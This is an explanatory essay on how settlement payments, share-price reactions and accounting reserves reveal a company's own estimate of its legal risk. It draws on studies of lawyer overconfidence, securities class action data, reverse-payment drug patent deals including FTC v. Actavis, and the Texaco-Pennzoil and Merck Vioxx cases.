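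Only 56% of the lawyers reached the minimum goal they had set. Those who had put their chances at 86% to 100% reached it 70% of the time, according to *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, a press release from UC Irvine, the university of Elizabeth Loftus, one of the researchers. Loftus says in the release that the more confident lawyers were, the more likely they were to fall short. This makes sense if she means that their results fell further below their predictions, since the most confident lawyers reached their minimum more often than lawyers overall. Their confidence was therefore somewhat informative, but much too high. A Dutch study of criminal lawyers by Marijke Malsch also found that the more confident ones did better.

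Small overstatements of confidence can lead to large errors about risk. If a firm's lawyer is 93% sure of winning, the firm puts its chance of losing at 7%. But if lawyers who are that sure win 70% of the time, the real chance of losing is 30%, more than four times as high. With an award of 100 and a defense that costs 10, the firm would pay no more than 17 to settle a case that would cost it 40 on average at trial. An outsider who correctly inferred the firm's belief from that payment would still think the claim was far weaker than it was.

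The 70% figure may not apply to a large company's lawyers. It combines plaintiffs' lawyers, defense lawyers and prosecutors, and a lawyer can miss a self-chosen goal without losing the case. The researchers also had to drop 39% of the original cases because their trial dates moved past the end of the study. An insurer with thousands of similar claims can check its predictions against results in a way that a lawyer with a handful of trials can't, and people generally need that kind of feedback to become accurate.

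Lawyers with more years in practice were no better at this. The researchers asked some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before giving their estimates, a technique that has worked on other kinds of prediction, but those lawyers were just as overconfident. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that the job encourages overconfidence, because lawyers have to argue with conviction and clients prefer to hire confident ones.

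### The same file read from two sides

Experiments that assign sides at random rule out the possibility that lawyers are overconfident simply because they chose clients they believed in. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues had 160 students act for either the plaintiff or the defendant in a mock suit, in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a car driver. All read the same facts. Before negotiating, each predicted what a judge would award and named the settlement that a neutral person would think fair.

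Students tended to overestimate the strength of the side they were assigned, which made the talks more likely to fail. Hippel and Hoeppner replicated the result in 2019. Babcock and Loewenstein's 1997 review, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concludes that the bias arises because people give more weight to the parts of the file that help their side. Correcting the bias led to fewer failed negotiations.

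In the experiments, both sides had the whole file from the start and still disagreed, which counts against the theory that two sides disagree only because they have different information. A firm whose lawyers have read every document may therefore misjudge its legal risk in good faith. Students in a mock case had much less at stake than a company's lawyers do, but Babcock and Loewenstein also report signs of the bias in a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

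If each side overestimates its own chances, the settlement can be a more accurate guide to the plaintiff's true chance of winning than either side's estimate. Suppose the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning 100, but the firm thinks it is 30% and the plaintiff thinks it is 50%. If a trial would cost each side 15, the firm will pay up to 45 and the plaintiff will accept as little as 35, so splitting the difference gives a settlement of 40. Dividing that by the award of 100 gives the true 40% chance, while the firm's confidential estimate is 10 points too low.

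The two biases cancel exactly only because they are equal. If the plaintiff had judged the case correctly and only the firm was too hopeful, they would settle for 35, which is still closer to the truth than the firm's estimate of 30. This kind of cancellation may partly explain why the average settlement in New York came so close to the average trial result.

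## Securities and patent settlements measured against the strength of the case

Researchers could study insurers' files and lawyers' forecasts only with the help of the people who held them, but outsiders can estimate the stakes in shareholder and drug patent suits from public figures. Shareholder suits follow a fall in a company's share price, so anyone with trading records can estimate what investors lost. Drug patent suits concern a monopoly whose profits analysts can estimate from sales. Researchers can therefore ask whether companies pay more, relative to the stakes, when their case is weaker.

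### The dispute over a going rate

In a securities class action, investors claim that a company misled them and that its share price dropped when the truth came out. Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, a federal anti-fraud rule, so the investors must show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. If the misleading statement appeared in the documents for a sale of new shares, they can also sue under the Securities Act of 1933, usually without proving intent.

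If companies paid the trial value, a claim with a 40% chance of success would settle for about twice the share of investors' losses that a claim with a 20% chance would. In *Do the Merits Matter?* (1991), the law professor Janet Cooper Alexander looked for such differences among seventeen computer companies that went public in the first half of 1983. Shareholders sued nine of them, and eight suits had settled when she wrote. Most settled for about 25% of the losses at stake, and she attributed the exceptions to things other than the merits. Since the eight claims presumably varied in strength, she concluded that strength did not seem to be a significant factor.

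If she was right, an outsider who divides the payment by the losses will get about 25% for honest and dishonest companies alike.

Supporters of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 relied heavily on her article. In 1996, Leonard Simon and William Dato attacked it in *Legislating on a False Foundation*. They were lawyers at Milberg Weiss, a firm that represented shareholders in these suits, and their data came from consultants who often testified for shareholders. They repeated the study after correcting what they considered errors and omissions. Their eleven settlements ranged from 2% to nearly 70% of the losses, and only five fell between 20% and 30%. When they also adjusted the losses for movements in the whole stock market, the settlements ranged from 3% to 80%, and three fell between 20% and 30%.

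These results are evidence against a going rate, but they don't show that the merits caused the spread, since a company with little money may settle a strong claim for 2%. Simon and Dato have better evidence from extreme cases. Investors in the failed Lincoln Savings recovered about $250 million of their $288 million in losses. In a suit against the brokerage Hibbard Brown, the judge approved a tiny settlement because extensive discovery had made it reasonably clear that the plaintiffs never had a valid claim. The strength of a case evidently matters when everyone can see it, but most claims are much less clear than these two.

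The 1995 Act made weak claims harder to bring. Investors now have to state facts that point strongly to intent, and they normally can't get the company's documents until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. In *Do the Merits Matter More?*, Marilyn Johnson, Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard (2007) found that after the Act, technology companies' risk of being sued became more closely tied to signs of fraud, such as corrected earnings reports and unusual share sales by insiders.

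Today the merits seem to matter most at the motion to dismiss. According to the D&O Diary's *NERA* (2026), a blog post on the consulting firm NERA's annual report, defendants filed the motion in 96% of cases from 2016 to 2025. Plaintiffs dropped 21% of those suits, and judges ruled on the motion in 73%. Judges granted it in 62% of those rulings and let at least part of the suit continue in the other 38%. In 2025, 155 suits ended in dismissal and 79 in settlement. In the first half of 2026, there were 65 dismissals and 40 settlements, according to NERA's *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* (2026).

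Baker and Griffith (2009), in *How the Merits Matter*, interviewed lawyers on both sides, insurers' claims managers, insurance brokers, mediators and expert witnesses, and found that nearly every securities suit that survives a motion to dismiss ends in a payment. Knowing that a company settled therefore adds almost nothing to what the judge's ruling already revealed. Any further clue to the company's own estimate of its legal risk has to come from the amount it paid.

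### Insurance money

Insurers, rather than the companies being sued, often pay securities settlements. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers legal claims against a company's managers. Most large public companies have extended it to securities claims against the company itself, according to *Litigation trends* (2018), an article in the insurance trade magazine PropertyCasualty360. Because the policy then covers everyone on the defense side, the company and its managers often try to settle at any price within the policy's limit.

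A hypothetical example that ignores legal bills shows how an insurance limit can shape a settlement. Two companies each face a possible award of 200 and have 40 of insurance. The first thinks it has a 10% chance of losing, so its expected award at trial is 20. It still wants its insurer to settle for 40, because that would cost the company nothing, while a trial would carry a 10% chance of owing the 160 that insurance doesn't cover. The second thinks it has a 60% chance of losing, which makes its expected award 120, but it is almost out of cash. The plaintiffs accept 40 because they could not collect much more even if they won.

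If both companies settle for 40 when the award would be 200, an outsider who divides the settlement by the award will infer that each had a 20% chance of losing. The first company put its chance at 10% and the second at 60%, but the limit raised the first company's payment and capped the second's.

The first company's insurer would object, because a trial would cost it only 4 on average, a one-in-ten chance of losing its 40. But American insurers can't simply refuse a reasonable settlement within the policy's limit, and the company and its lawyers, who are best placed to judge whether a settlement is reasonable, want the insurer to pay. Baker and Griffith write that plaintiffs and defendants collude to pressure the insurer into terms that may not reflect the merits. Richard Squire (2012), a law professor at Fordham, argues that the insurer's duty to contribute leads to settlements that overcompensate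 plaintiffs and encourages doubtful suits.

Squire suggests letting insurers and companies settle separately for their own parts of the possible award. In the example, the insurer would pay about 4 for its exposure to the first 40, and the company would pay about 16 for its exposure to the rest. The total would equal the trial value of 20, and the company's 16 would be a clue to its beliefs because it would be spending its own money. Squire adds that managers have private reasons to prefer the present system.

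An outsider who knew the policy limit could at least tell whether a settlement had stopped at that limit. Baker and Griffith want companies to disclose their D&O insurance and settlement terms for similar reasons. They also found that lawyers set amounts by looking at earlier settlements, which had the same distortions. Two cases may therefore settle for similar amounts only because the lawyers in one used the other as a benchmark. Their interviews did suggest that the merits had some influence, including what they call the "sex appeal" of the evidence of wrongdoing.

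### Settlements as a share of investors' losses

The consulting firm Cornerstone Research estimates investors' losses with methods close to those plaintiffs' lawyers use, and calls the result plaintiff-style damages. In its review of 2025, *Securities Class Action Settlements*, the median settlement under Rule 10b-5 was 6.5% of plaintiff-style damages, down from 7.3% for 2016 to 2024. The median for the first half of 2026 was 5.4%, according to the 2026 midyear edition.

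A company that settles for about 6% of estimated damages does not necessarily think it has a 6% chance of losing. Cornerstone warns that its figure, plaintiff-style damages, doesn't measure investors' actual economic losses, and a jury might award much less. If the realistic award were a third of that figure, a payment of 6.5% would match an almost 20% chance of losing. Cornerstone's annual medians for settled cases ran from $141 million to $348 million over the past decade. NERA's report on 2025, *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation*, uses a larger measure called Investor Losses, with annual medians from $358 million to $1.8 billion. Dividing the same payment by NERA's figure would give a much lower percentage.

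Comparisons between cases are safer, because many of the errors in the yardstick then cancel out. The largest difference is between small and large cases:

| Plaintiff-style damages | Median settlement as a share of damages, 2016–2024 |
|---|---|
| Under $25 million | 22.9% |
| $25–74 million | 10.3% |
| $75–149 million | 8.0% |
| $150–249 million | 6.9% |
| $250–499 million | 6.0% |
| $500–999 million | 4.3% |
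| Over $1 billion | 3.6% |

It is implausible that small companies are six times as likely to have committed fraud. Fixed legal costs make up more of a small settlement, while insurance limits and the company's own resources hold down large ones. A larger share of big cases probably also explains the fall in the overall median in 2026. More than a third of the settlements in the first half of the year involved damages above $1.5 billion, compared with 14% from 2017 to 2025.

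Janet Cooper Alexander's 25% may reflect the small size of the cases she studied, which were suits against young companies over new share issues. In recent suits brought only under the 1933 Act with less than $50 million at stake, the median settlement was 20.4% of estimated damages. The two figures use different estimates of the losses, so their similarity may be a coincidence.

A large settlement may reflect the size of the case more than the firm's guilt. In 2025, securities suits led by a pension fund or other institutional investor settled for a median of $38 million, and the rest for a median of $8 million. As a share of damages, the medians were almost identical, at 6.6% and 6.3%.

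Other comparisons do show that legal strength affects settlements. From 2016 to 2025, suits brought only under Rule 10b-5 settled for a median of 6.8% of damages. Suits that added a claim under the 1933 Act, where investors usually don't have to prove intent, settled for 10.8%, although typical damages were about the same.

Settlements follow a similar pattern by stage of the case once size is taken into account. The first two columns of figures in the table below are Cornerstone's. The last is a rough calculation that divides the median payment at each stage by the median share to estimate damages, then shows what cases of that size typically paid.

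| When the company settled | Settlements, 2016–2025 | Median share of damages | Typical share for that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a motion to dismiss | 64 | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| While that motion was pending | 113 | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| After the ruling, before a request for class certification | 223 | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| While class certification was pending | 144 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| After that ruling, before a motion for summary judgment | 111 | 8.0% | 6.0% |
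| While summary judgment was pending | 41 | 7.0% | 4.3% |
| After the summary judgment ruling | 32 | 9.3% | 4.3% |

Companies that settled while a motion to dismiss was pending paid less than usual for the size of the case. Those that settled after a ruling on summary judgment paid about twice as much as usual. Plaintiffs who get that far have a better chance of winning, so this is the pattern one would expect if the merits affect the price. The handful of cases that settled before any motion don't fit the pattern, perhaps because they are close in size to the smallest cases, which settle for a far larger share of the amount at stake.

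About three-quarters of the settlements came after a ruling on the motion to dismiss, which means much of the information behind this pattern was public. A company that pays 9% after losing its motion for summary judgment may just be reacting to the ruling, without revealing anything new about its own view of the case.

Location can matter as much as the stage of the case. Over the same ten years, the median was 4.1% in the First Circuit, which covers much of New England, and 10.1% in the Tenth, which covers several western states. Those medians come from only 21 and 23 cases, respectively. An outsider should therefore compare a payment with others from the same circuit when there are enough of them.

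### How well public facts predict the amount

Cornerstone lists nine public characteristics that together explain about 75% of the variation in settlement amounts. The most important is plaintiff-style damages. The others include the company's total assets, accounting irregularities, related criminal charges and a parallel derivative suit, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Payments tended to be lower if the company had gone bankrupt or a major exchange had removed its shares. Some of these characteristics are also evidence of wrongdoing. The median settlement was $32 million in cases with accounting irregularities and $13 million in those without.

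McShane, Watson and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Securities Fraud Settlements and Amounts*, built a more elaborate model of suits filed after the 1995 reform. It first predicts whether a case will settle, from factors such as the company's share return over the period of the alleged fraud. It then predicts the amount, from factors such as the company's market value and how newsworthy the case is.

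The Bayesian hierarchical model estimates a separate tendency for each court and each industry, based partly on all the other cases. The estimate for a court with only three settlements stays close to the general average, while the estimate for a court with three hundred depends mostly on that court's own record. For each case, the model gives a range of likely amounts as well as a best guess.

The width of those ranges differed substantially from case to case. One settlement might be fairly easy to predict, while another could plausibly be several times larger or smaller than the best guess. A single margin of error for all settlements would therefore be misleading. A payment of twice the predicted amount should surprise an outsider more where the range was narrow.

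Cornerstone's figures give a sense of how far settlements typically fall from the predicted amounts. From 2016 to 2024, 27% of settlements were under $5 million and 31% were $25 million or more. If the amounts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the nine characteristics explain 75% of the variation on that scale, about two-thirds of settlements would fall between half and twice the predicted amount. One in twenty would differ from it by more than a factor of four.

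An unexpectedly large settlement is only limited evidence that a company has a secret. Suppose that companies with damaging emails in their files pay, on average, twice what public facts predict, and that their payments vary as widely as those of other companies. A company with a predicted settlement of $20 million pays $40 million. That payment is only about 1.6 times as likely if the emails exist as if they don't, so an outsider who started with a 10% suspicion should raise it to about 15%. A payment of $80 million would raise it to about 30%. Even then, the company may have had a larger insurance policy.

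### Paying a rival to stay out of the market

In most settlements, the defendant pays the plaintiff. But some drug patent suits end in a reverse payment, in which the maker of a brand-name drug pays the generic rival it is suing, and the rival agrees to delay its product. American law lets the brand-name maker sue before the rival has sold any copies. The rival typically replies that the patent is invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe it. Because the patent holder has suffered no losses yet, the rival usually owes nothing, while the holder has a monopoly to protect.

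The payment sets a limit on how confident the holder can have been. Suppose the drug will earn the holder 1,000 over the rest of the patent if nobody competes, and 400 if the rival enters now. The holder puts its chance of winning the suit at w, and a trial would cost it c. If it goes to trial, it expects

1,000w + 400(1 − w) − c

If it pays X and the rival stays out until the patent expires, it gets 1,000 − X. A holder that cares only about its average earnings will prefer the deal if 1,000 − X is at least as large as the expected result of a trial, which rearranges to

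w ≤ 1 − (X − c) / 600

If a patent holder stands to lose 600 of profit to competition, and it pays 200 to settle a case that would have cost 20 to try, it must have put its chance of losing at no less than (200 − 20)/600, or 30%, and its chance of winning at no more than 70%. The same bound applies to an ordinary defendant who settles, with the award in place of the lost profit.

Many deals let the rival enter before the patent expires. If the deal preserves only 80% of the patent's remaining value, it is worth less to the holder, and the ceiling on w falls from 70% to 50%. In general, the ceiling is the share of the monopoly that the deal preserves, minus (X − c)/600. A holder that pays more than the cost of trial must therefore be getting more protection than it expected from the court, and customers pay for the extra protection through higher prices. A smaller payment doesn't show whether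 the deal gives the holder more or less protection than it expected from the court.

Joshua Gans and Lisa Cameron's *An Empirical Approach To Reverse Payment Settlements* (Law360, 2015) derives a lower bound on a drug maker's chance of losing a patent case and applies it to two hypothetical drugs. The first earns about $1.3 billion a year, and competition would cost its maker more than $7 billion in today's money. If the maker pays $400 million to settle and a trial would cost $10 million, its chance of losing must be at least 5%. The second drug earns $58 million a year, and competition would cost its maker $306 million. Paying $300 million to settle implies at least a 95% chance of losing. The smaller payment is much stronger evidence of a weak patent because it is nearly everything the maker could lose.

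Gans and Cameron suggest that a company could use the method to show that its payment was consistent with a strong patent. But like any settlement payment, the $400 million indicates only the payer's minimum chance of losing, so it is consistent with either a 95% or a 10% chance of winning.

How much the holder actually pays depends on what the rival will accept, and that is usually far less than the holder could afford. Return to the example, and suppose that the rival would earn 150 if it won, because competition pushes prices down. A trial would also cost the rival 20, and both sides agree on w:

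| Holder's chance of winning | Least the rival accepts | Most the holder pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 80 |
| 70% | 25 | 200 |
| 50% | 55 | 320 |
| 10% | 115 | 560 |

A modest payment is poor evidence that a patent is strong. A payment of 120 fits any chance of the patent holder winning from about 7% to 83%. A payment of 200 fits a chance as high as 70%, but would mean a 47% chance if the two sides split the difference. The settlement itself is also poor evidence. The two companies together would earn 1,000 if the rival stayed out and 550 if they competed, so they have a reason to make a deal however weak the patent is.

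### *Actavis* and the disagreement over risk

The US Supreme Court adopted a version of this inference in *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis* (2013). Solvay, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, had sued Actavis over a planned generic. Under the settlement, Actavis agreed to wait until 2015, more than five years before the patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to doctors. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that the promotion was worth little and that Solvay was really paying for the delay.

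In FTC v. Actavis (2013), the Supreme Court voted five to three to let an antitrust case over a patent settlement go ahead. Justice Breyer wrote that the size of an unexplained payment from the patent holder to its rival can be a "workable surrogate for a patent's weakness", which would spare judges a trial of the patent itself. The holder can explain a payment by pointing to the legal costs it saved or to real services from the rival, and those amounts are subtracted from the payment before anyone draws an inference about the patent.

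Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that a holder might be 95% sure of its patent and still pay a great deal to remove the other 5%, if it disliked risk or litigation enough. Gans and Cameron concede that their bound assumes a holder that is indifferent to risk. In the example, such a holder would pay up to 50 if it were 95% sure of winning. If the drug were its only asset and its owners found each halving of their wealth equally painful, it would pay up to about 65. For the same owners, a payment of 200 would imply a chance of winning of 79% or less, where the formula gives 70%. So an ordinary dislike of risk loosens the bound, but a holder that was 95% sure and paid 200 would have to fear a loss far more than these owners do. Large drug companies with many products have less reason than most to fear a loss that much.

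Breyer instead wrote that even if a small risk to a very valuable patent explained the payment, the payment would still probably serve to prevent the risk of competition, which is the harm antitrust law is meant to stop. On this view, the Court doesn't need to know what the patent holder believed about that risk.

Aaron Edlin and colleagues argued in *Activating Actavis* (2013) that when a patent holder pays a rival more than the saved legal costs plus the value of any services, the payment shows that the settlement keeps the rival out for longer than the expected result of the lawsuit would. Barry Harris, Kevin Murphy, Robert Willig and Matthew Wright replied in 2014 that a payment can make possible a settlement that benefits consumers, for example when the rival is too optimistic about winning to accept a reasonable entry date without one.

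The reply holds only if the holder is risk-averse or underrates its own patent. Suppose the patent has ten years left and a court would uphold it 90% of the time, but the holder puts the chance at 70% and the rival puts it at 10%. Without a payment, the rival insists on entering within about 2.3 years, the holder refuses any date before about 6.7 years, and they go to court. If the holder pays the rival 100, both would accept entry after 8.4 years. Customers then get 1.6 years of competition before the patent expires, compared with an average of one year if the case went to trial. If the holder's 70% were correct, a trial would give customers three years on average, and the same deal would leave them worse off.

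Either way, the payment of 100 in this example implies that the holder put its chance of winning at about 71% or less. Whether the deal harmed anyone depends on how strong the patent really was. The economists who reject the inference from large payments mostly dispute the step from the holder's belief to the patent's actual strength.

Share prices offer a check that doesn't depend on the holder's own estimate. Keith Drake, Martha Starr and Thomas McGuire (2014) found that brand-name companies' shares rose by about 6% on average when they announced settlements that appeared to include a reverse payment. Settlements without one had no significant effect. If relief at the end of a lawsuit explained the rise, shares should have risen after both kinds of settlement.

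A rise in the share price when a settlement is announced can also turn the ceiling into an estimate. In the example, a company that pays 200 for full exclusion has a drug worth 800 after the deal. If the company's market value rose by 60 on the announcement, investors had valued the drug at 740 when they expected a trial, so they put the chance of winning at 60%, below the ceiling of 70%. If they had partly expected the settlement, their estimate was lower still. This method gives the investors' estimate rather than the company's, but it doesn't require access to confidential files.

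### What courts have done with the inference

Courts have since had to decide which payments count and what they prove. In 2015 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that a payment does not have to be in cash to count. GlaxoSmithKline had promised not to sell its own generic version of the epilepsy drug Lamictal to compete with its rival's, which could be worth a great deal to the rival. The value of such a promise is much harder for an outsider to measure, because it depends on sales that never took place.

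The California Supreme Court went furthest in adopting the economic reasoning. Its 2015 *Cipro* decision summed up the relation as "stronger patent, smaller settlement; weaker patent, bigger settlement" and held that a patent holder is entitled only to the profits from the patent's average expected life. Gans and Cameron show how their bound could be used to calculate that life. With ten years left and a 5% chance of losing, the expected life is 9.5 years, but this is a maximum because the payment implies a chance of at least 5%. The payment can also reveal only what the holder believes about its patent, which the court said doesn't matter.

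In 2021 the Fifth Circuit upheld an FTC ruling against Impax, a generic drug maker that had accepted a reverse payment over the painkiller Opana ER. The court did not need to decide who would have won the patent suit, because the payment could serve as a sign of the patent's weakness, as Justice Breyer had described in FTC v. Actavis.

Private plaintiffs, who have to prove that the deal cost them money, have had less success. In the first jury trial after *Actavis*, over the heartburn drug Nexium, the jury found in 2014 that AstraZeneca had made a large and unjustified payment to a generic maker. AstraZeneca still won, because the jury was not persuaded that a generic would otherwise have arrived sooner. In a 2017 case over a settlement involving the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL, the Third Circuit held that a large payment did not by itself prove that the generic maker would have won its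 patent suit.

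## Share prices, legal reserves and risk disclosures

Keith Drake and colleagues used share prices to find out what investors thought of drug patent settlements. Researchers can do the same for any listed company's lawsuits. Listed companies must also publish accounts, in which managers record some of the legal losses they expect. An outsider can therefore compare a settlement with investors' earlier forecast and sometimes with the company's own.

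### Reading a share price

An event study separates a share's reaction to a piece of news from its ordinary movements. The researcher first uses earlier trading days, often about a year of them, to estimate how the share usually moves with the whole market. The abnormal return on the day of the news is then

AR = R − (a + b·R_m)

where R is the share's return that day, R_m is the market's return, and a and b come from the earlier days. Suppose a is close to zero and b is 1.2. On the day a company announces a settlement, the market rises by 0.5% and the company's shares rise by 1.6%. The market explains 0.6 points of that, so the abnormal return is 1%. If the company is worth $10 billion, its value has risen by $100 million for reasons of its own.

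If a company's market value rises by $100 million when it announces a $200 million settlement, and nothing else affected the price that day, investors must have expected the suit to cost $300 million, including legal bills. The rise measures how much the deal surprised investors, so it doesn't show whether the company expected to lose $250 million or $900 million at trial.

A fall in the share price when a company settles is more suggestive. If the company pays $200 million and its value drops by $100 million, investors had expected the case to cost only $100 million. The company, which had seen its own files, was willing to pay twice that. It may have known something bad about the case, or it may have had other reasons to pay.

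The share price move when a settlement is announced can also understate what the company saved. If investors already thought a $200 million settlement was 80% likely, and that a trial would cost $400 million, they expected the company to lose $240 million on average. The announcement then adds only $40 million to the company's value, although settling saved $200 million compared with a trial.

Even when a settlement surprises investors, the effect may be impossible to detect in the share price. Shares often move by 1% or 2% a day for no obvious reason, which is $100 million to $200 million for a $10 billion company. Averaging over many settlements reduces this noise. If the random daily movement is typically 1.5%, the average over 400 unrelated settlements has a typical error of less than 0.1%. Event studies are therefore much better at describing groups of settlements than at interpreting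 a single one.

### Value that neither side receives

The dispute between Texaco and Pennzoil was an exception because it was enormous relative to the size of the companies. Pennzoil had agreed to buy part of Getty Oil, but Texaco bought Getty instead. In November 1985 a Houston jury ordered Texaco to pay Pennzoil $10.53 billion. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, and that December the companies settled for $3 billion.

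*The Costs of Conflict Resolution and Financial Distress* (Cutler and Summers, 1988) tracks the share prices of Texaco and Pennzoil during their legal dispute. Pennzoil's shareholders gained only about 30 cents for every dollar Texaco's shareholders lost, even though a lawsuit between two companies mostly moves money from one to the other, apart from legal fees and taxes. Cutler and Summers put the combined loss to shareholders at roughly $2 billion and attributed much of it to the difficulty of running a company in financial distress. Shareholders recovered part of the loss when the companies settled.

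When a company in trouble settles a lawsuit, its value may rise partly because suppliers and lenders treat it normally again, which makes it harder to infer what investors had expected it to pay. Suppose a company pays $300 million and its value rises by $250 million. Adding the two figures implies that investors had expected a cost of $550 million. But if $100 million of the rise came from better treatment by suppliers and lenders, investors had expected the company to pay the plaintiff only $450 million.

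Texaco's payment is also a poor guide to its odds of losing. The company paid 28% of the verdict even though it had already lost before the jury and in the Texas courts. Pennzoil accepted the large discount while Texaco was in bankruptcy and could still make one last appeal.

In *The Costs of Inefficient Bargaining and Financial Distress* (1994), Sanjai Bhagat, James Brickley and Jeffrey Coles looked for the same pattern in a large sample of lawsuits between companies. Defendants lost value when the suits began, while plaintiffs had no significant gain. The losses were larger for defendants closer to bankruptcy, and the two sides' combined value rose when they settled. In a later study with John Bizjak, Bhagat and Coles estimated that defendants lost an average of about 1% of their market value when a suit began.

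### Managers who settle for themselves

Haslem (2005), in *Managerial Opportunism during Corporate Litigation*, found that the defendant's shareholders did worse on average when their company settled than when it fought on to a court decision. One would expect them to welcome a settlement if it raises the combined value of the two companies. Haslem's explanation is that managers sometimes settle for their own benefit. A trial may expose a manager's mistakes or take up months of the manager's time, while the shareholders pay for the settlement.

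Settling to spare an executive from testifying would weaken even the minimum that a payment sets on a company's estimate of its risk. Suppose the award would be 500, the defense would cost 50, and the company puts its chance of losing at 20%, so a trial would cost it 150 on average. If its chief executive settles for 200 to avoid testifying, an outsider using the formula (S − c_d)/J would conclude that the company put its chance of losing at 30% or more, when its own estimate was 20%.

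Share prices could also fall because companies settle the suits that are worse than investors realize, and the payment exposes the danger. In that case, the managers served the shareholders well, and the payment was a good guide to what the managers knew. Evidence that shares fall further where shareholders have less control over managers would favor Haslem's account. In any one case, though, an outsider who sees the shares drop can't easily tell whether the manager was protecting a reputation or acting on bad news.

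### What the accounts record

American companies follow an accounting rule called ASC 450-20 when they decide whether to set aside money for a lawsuit. The rule sorts possible losses by how likely they are:

| Managers' view of the loss | Can they estimate it? | What goes in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Probable: likely to happen | Yes | A legal reserve for the best estimate |
| Probable | Only as a range, with no better figure inside it | A reserve for the low end, and a note of the possible extra loss |
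| Probable | No | No reserve, but a description of the dispute |
| Reasonably possible: more than remote but less than likely | Either way | No reserve, but a description and an estimate of the loss, or a statement that the company can't make one |
| Remote: only a slight chance | Either way | Usually nothing |

The low-end rule uses the most optimistic figure in the range because it is the loss a company can be most confident of. A company that will probably lose between 100 and 400 will probably lose at least 100, but it can't be as confident of losing any larger amount.

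In early 2019, Facebook, now Meta, expected a Federal Trade Commission penalty over its handling of users' data. It estimated the cost at $3 billion to $5 billion and recorded a reserve of $3 billion. The penalty that July was $5 billion, $2 billion more than the reserve but within the range Facebook had disclosed three months earlier in the accompanying note.

A reserve is therefore a poor estimate of trial value. A company with a 30% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected loss of 300 and records nothing. A company with an 80% chance of losing something between 100 and 400 may record 100, though its expected loss is about 200. The US rule gives no percentage for "likely", and accountants commonly read it as roughly 70% or more. International accounting rules treat a loss as probable when it is more likely than not, and use the midpoint of a range in which every figure is equally likely.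 So two companies with the same suit and the same 60% chance of losing could report quite different amounts if one follows US rules and the other follows international rules.

A company's reserves and settlements are not independent evidence of how it rates its legal risks. Accountants generally treat an offer to settle as showing that the company will probably lose at least the amount offered, so the offer itself can lead to a reserve. If a company reserves $50 million and then settles for $50 million, both figures may come from the same decision.

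The rule has a larger gap for hidden hazards. If nobody has made a claim and the injured people don't seem to know they could, the company has to disclose the possible loss only if it thinks that a claim is probable and that there is a reasonable possibility of losing. A manufacturer that knows a part is dangerous but thinks nobody will trace the injuries to it may be able to leave the possible loss out of its accounts altogether.

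### Why companies resist giving more

Suppose a company thinks a lawsuit will cost it between 80 and 200, and the plaintiff would have accepted 60. If she learns that the company has set aside 80, the settlement price goes up, because she can infer roughly the least the company expects to pay. In the bargaining models, the company would hide this information.

Companies reduce this danger by reporting one total for all their cases. At the end of June 2023, Microsoft had recorded $617 million for all its legal disputes and estimated that a further loss of about $600 million was reasonably possible. Neither figure is much use to someone suing Microsoft over one product, or to an outsider interested in that product.

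Plaintiffs have tried to get the reserves for individual cases in discovery. In *Simon v. G.D. Searle* (1987), a case about a contraceptive device, a federal appeals court reasoned that the reserve for a single case reveals the lawyers' thinking, which the law protects from opponents. It let the plaintiffs see documents with combined reserves because nobody could use them to work out the reserve for one case.

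The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, proposed in 2008 and again in 2010 that companies disclose more about their lawsuits. Investors had complained that the existing notes didn't help them judge the likelihood, timing or size of losses. Companies and their lawyers objected that the new figures would help their opponents, and the Board dropped the project in 2012. The objection has some force, because disclosure that makes a settlement more expensive hurts the shareholders it is meant to inform. But it also means that companies are least willing to publish the figures that would reveal most.

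Even the ranges that companies do publish can be too low. At the end of 2012, JPMorgan Chase estimated that its reasonably possible legal losses beyond its reserves ran from zero to about $6.1 billion. Its legal expense in 2013 was $11.1 billion, though some of that may have come from disputes that the range left out because the bank could not yet estimate them. Companies can also record too much. In 2019, Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded the whole of a €1.5 billion European fine over its advertising contracts while contesting it, and a court annulled the fine in 2024. People remember cases like these because the figures were wrong, so the cases don't show how often reserves are right.

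### Merck and Vioxx

The drug maker Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a clinical trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes. Merck's shares fell by 27% that day, cutting its market value by about $27 billion. Investors were pricing in both many lawsuits and the loss of a drug with sales of about $2.5 billion a year.

The first Vioxx verdict better isolates the effect of legal risk on Merck's share price. In August 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253 million to the widow of a man who had taken the drug. Texas law limited punitive damages, so Merck would have owed only about a tenth of that. Its shares still fell almost 8%, reducing its market value by about $5 billion. Investors evidently took the verdict as a sign of how the thousands of pending suits might go. An appeals court later overturned it.

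Analysts' published estimates of the total cost ranged from about $4 billion to as much as $50 billion. Merck's accounts were no help in choosing between them, because the company had a reserve for its legal defense, $858 million at the end of 2006, but none for paying plaintiffs. It said it would fight every case separately.

Juries in the Vioxx trials decided for Merck twelve times and for plaintiffs five times, though judges later set aside two of Merck's wins. In November 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the suits, with $4 billion for heart attacks and $850 million for strokes. Merck could have withdrawn if fewer than 85% of eligible claimants had joined. Its shares rose on the news, so investors had apparently feared something worse.

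The missing reserve was not necessarily dishonest. Merck had won twelve of seventeen verdicts, so it could reasonably have said that it would probably win any single case. But a loss that is not "probable" in any one case is certain across tens of thousands of cases if the company loses 29% of them. Merck could also have said that it had no reliable way to estimate the total. An outsider who read the zero as Merck's own forecast would have been wrong by $4.85 billion. The defense reserve was a better clue, because it showed that Merck was preparing for years of trials.

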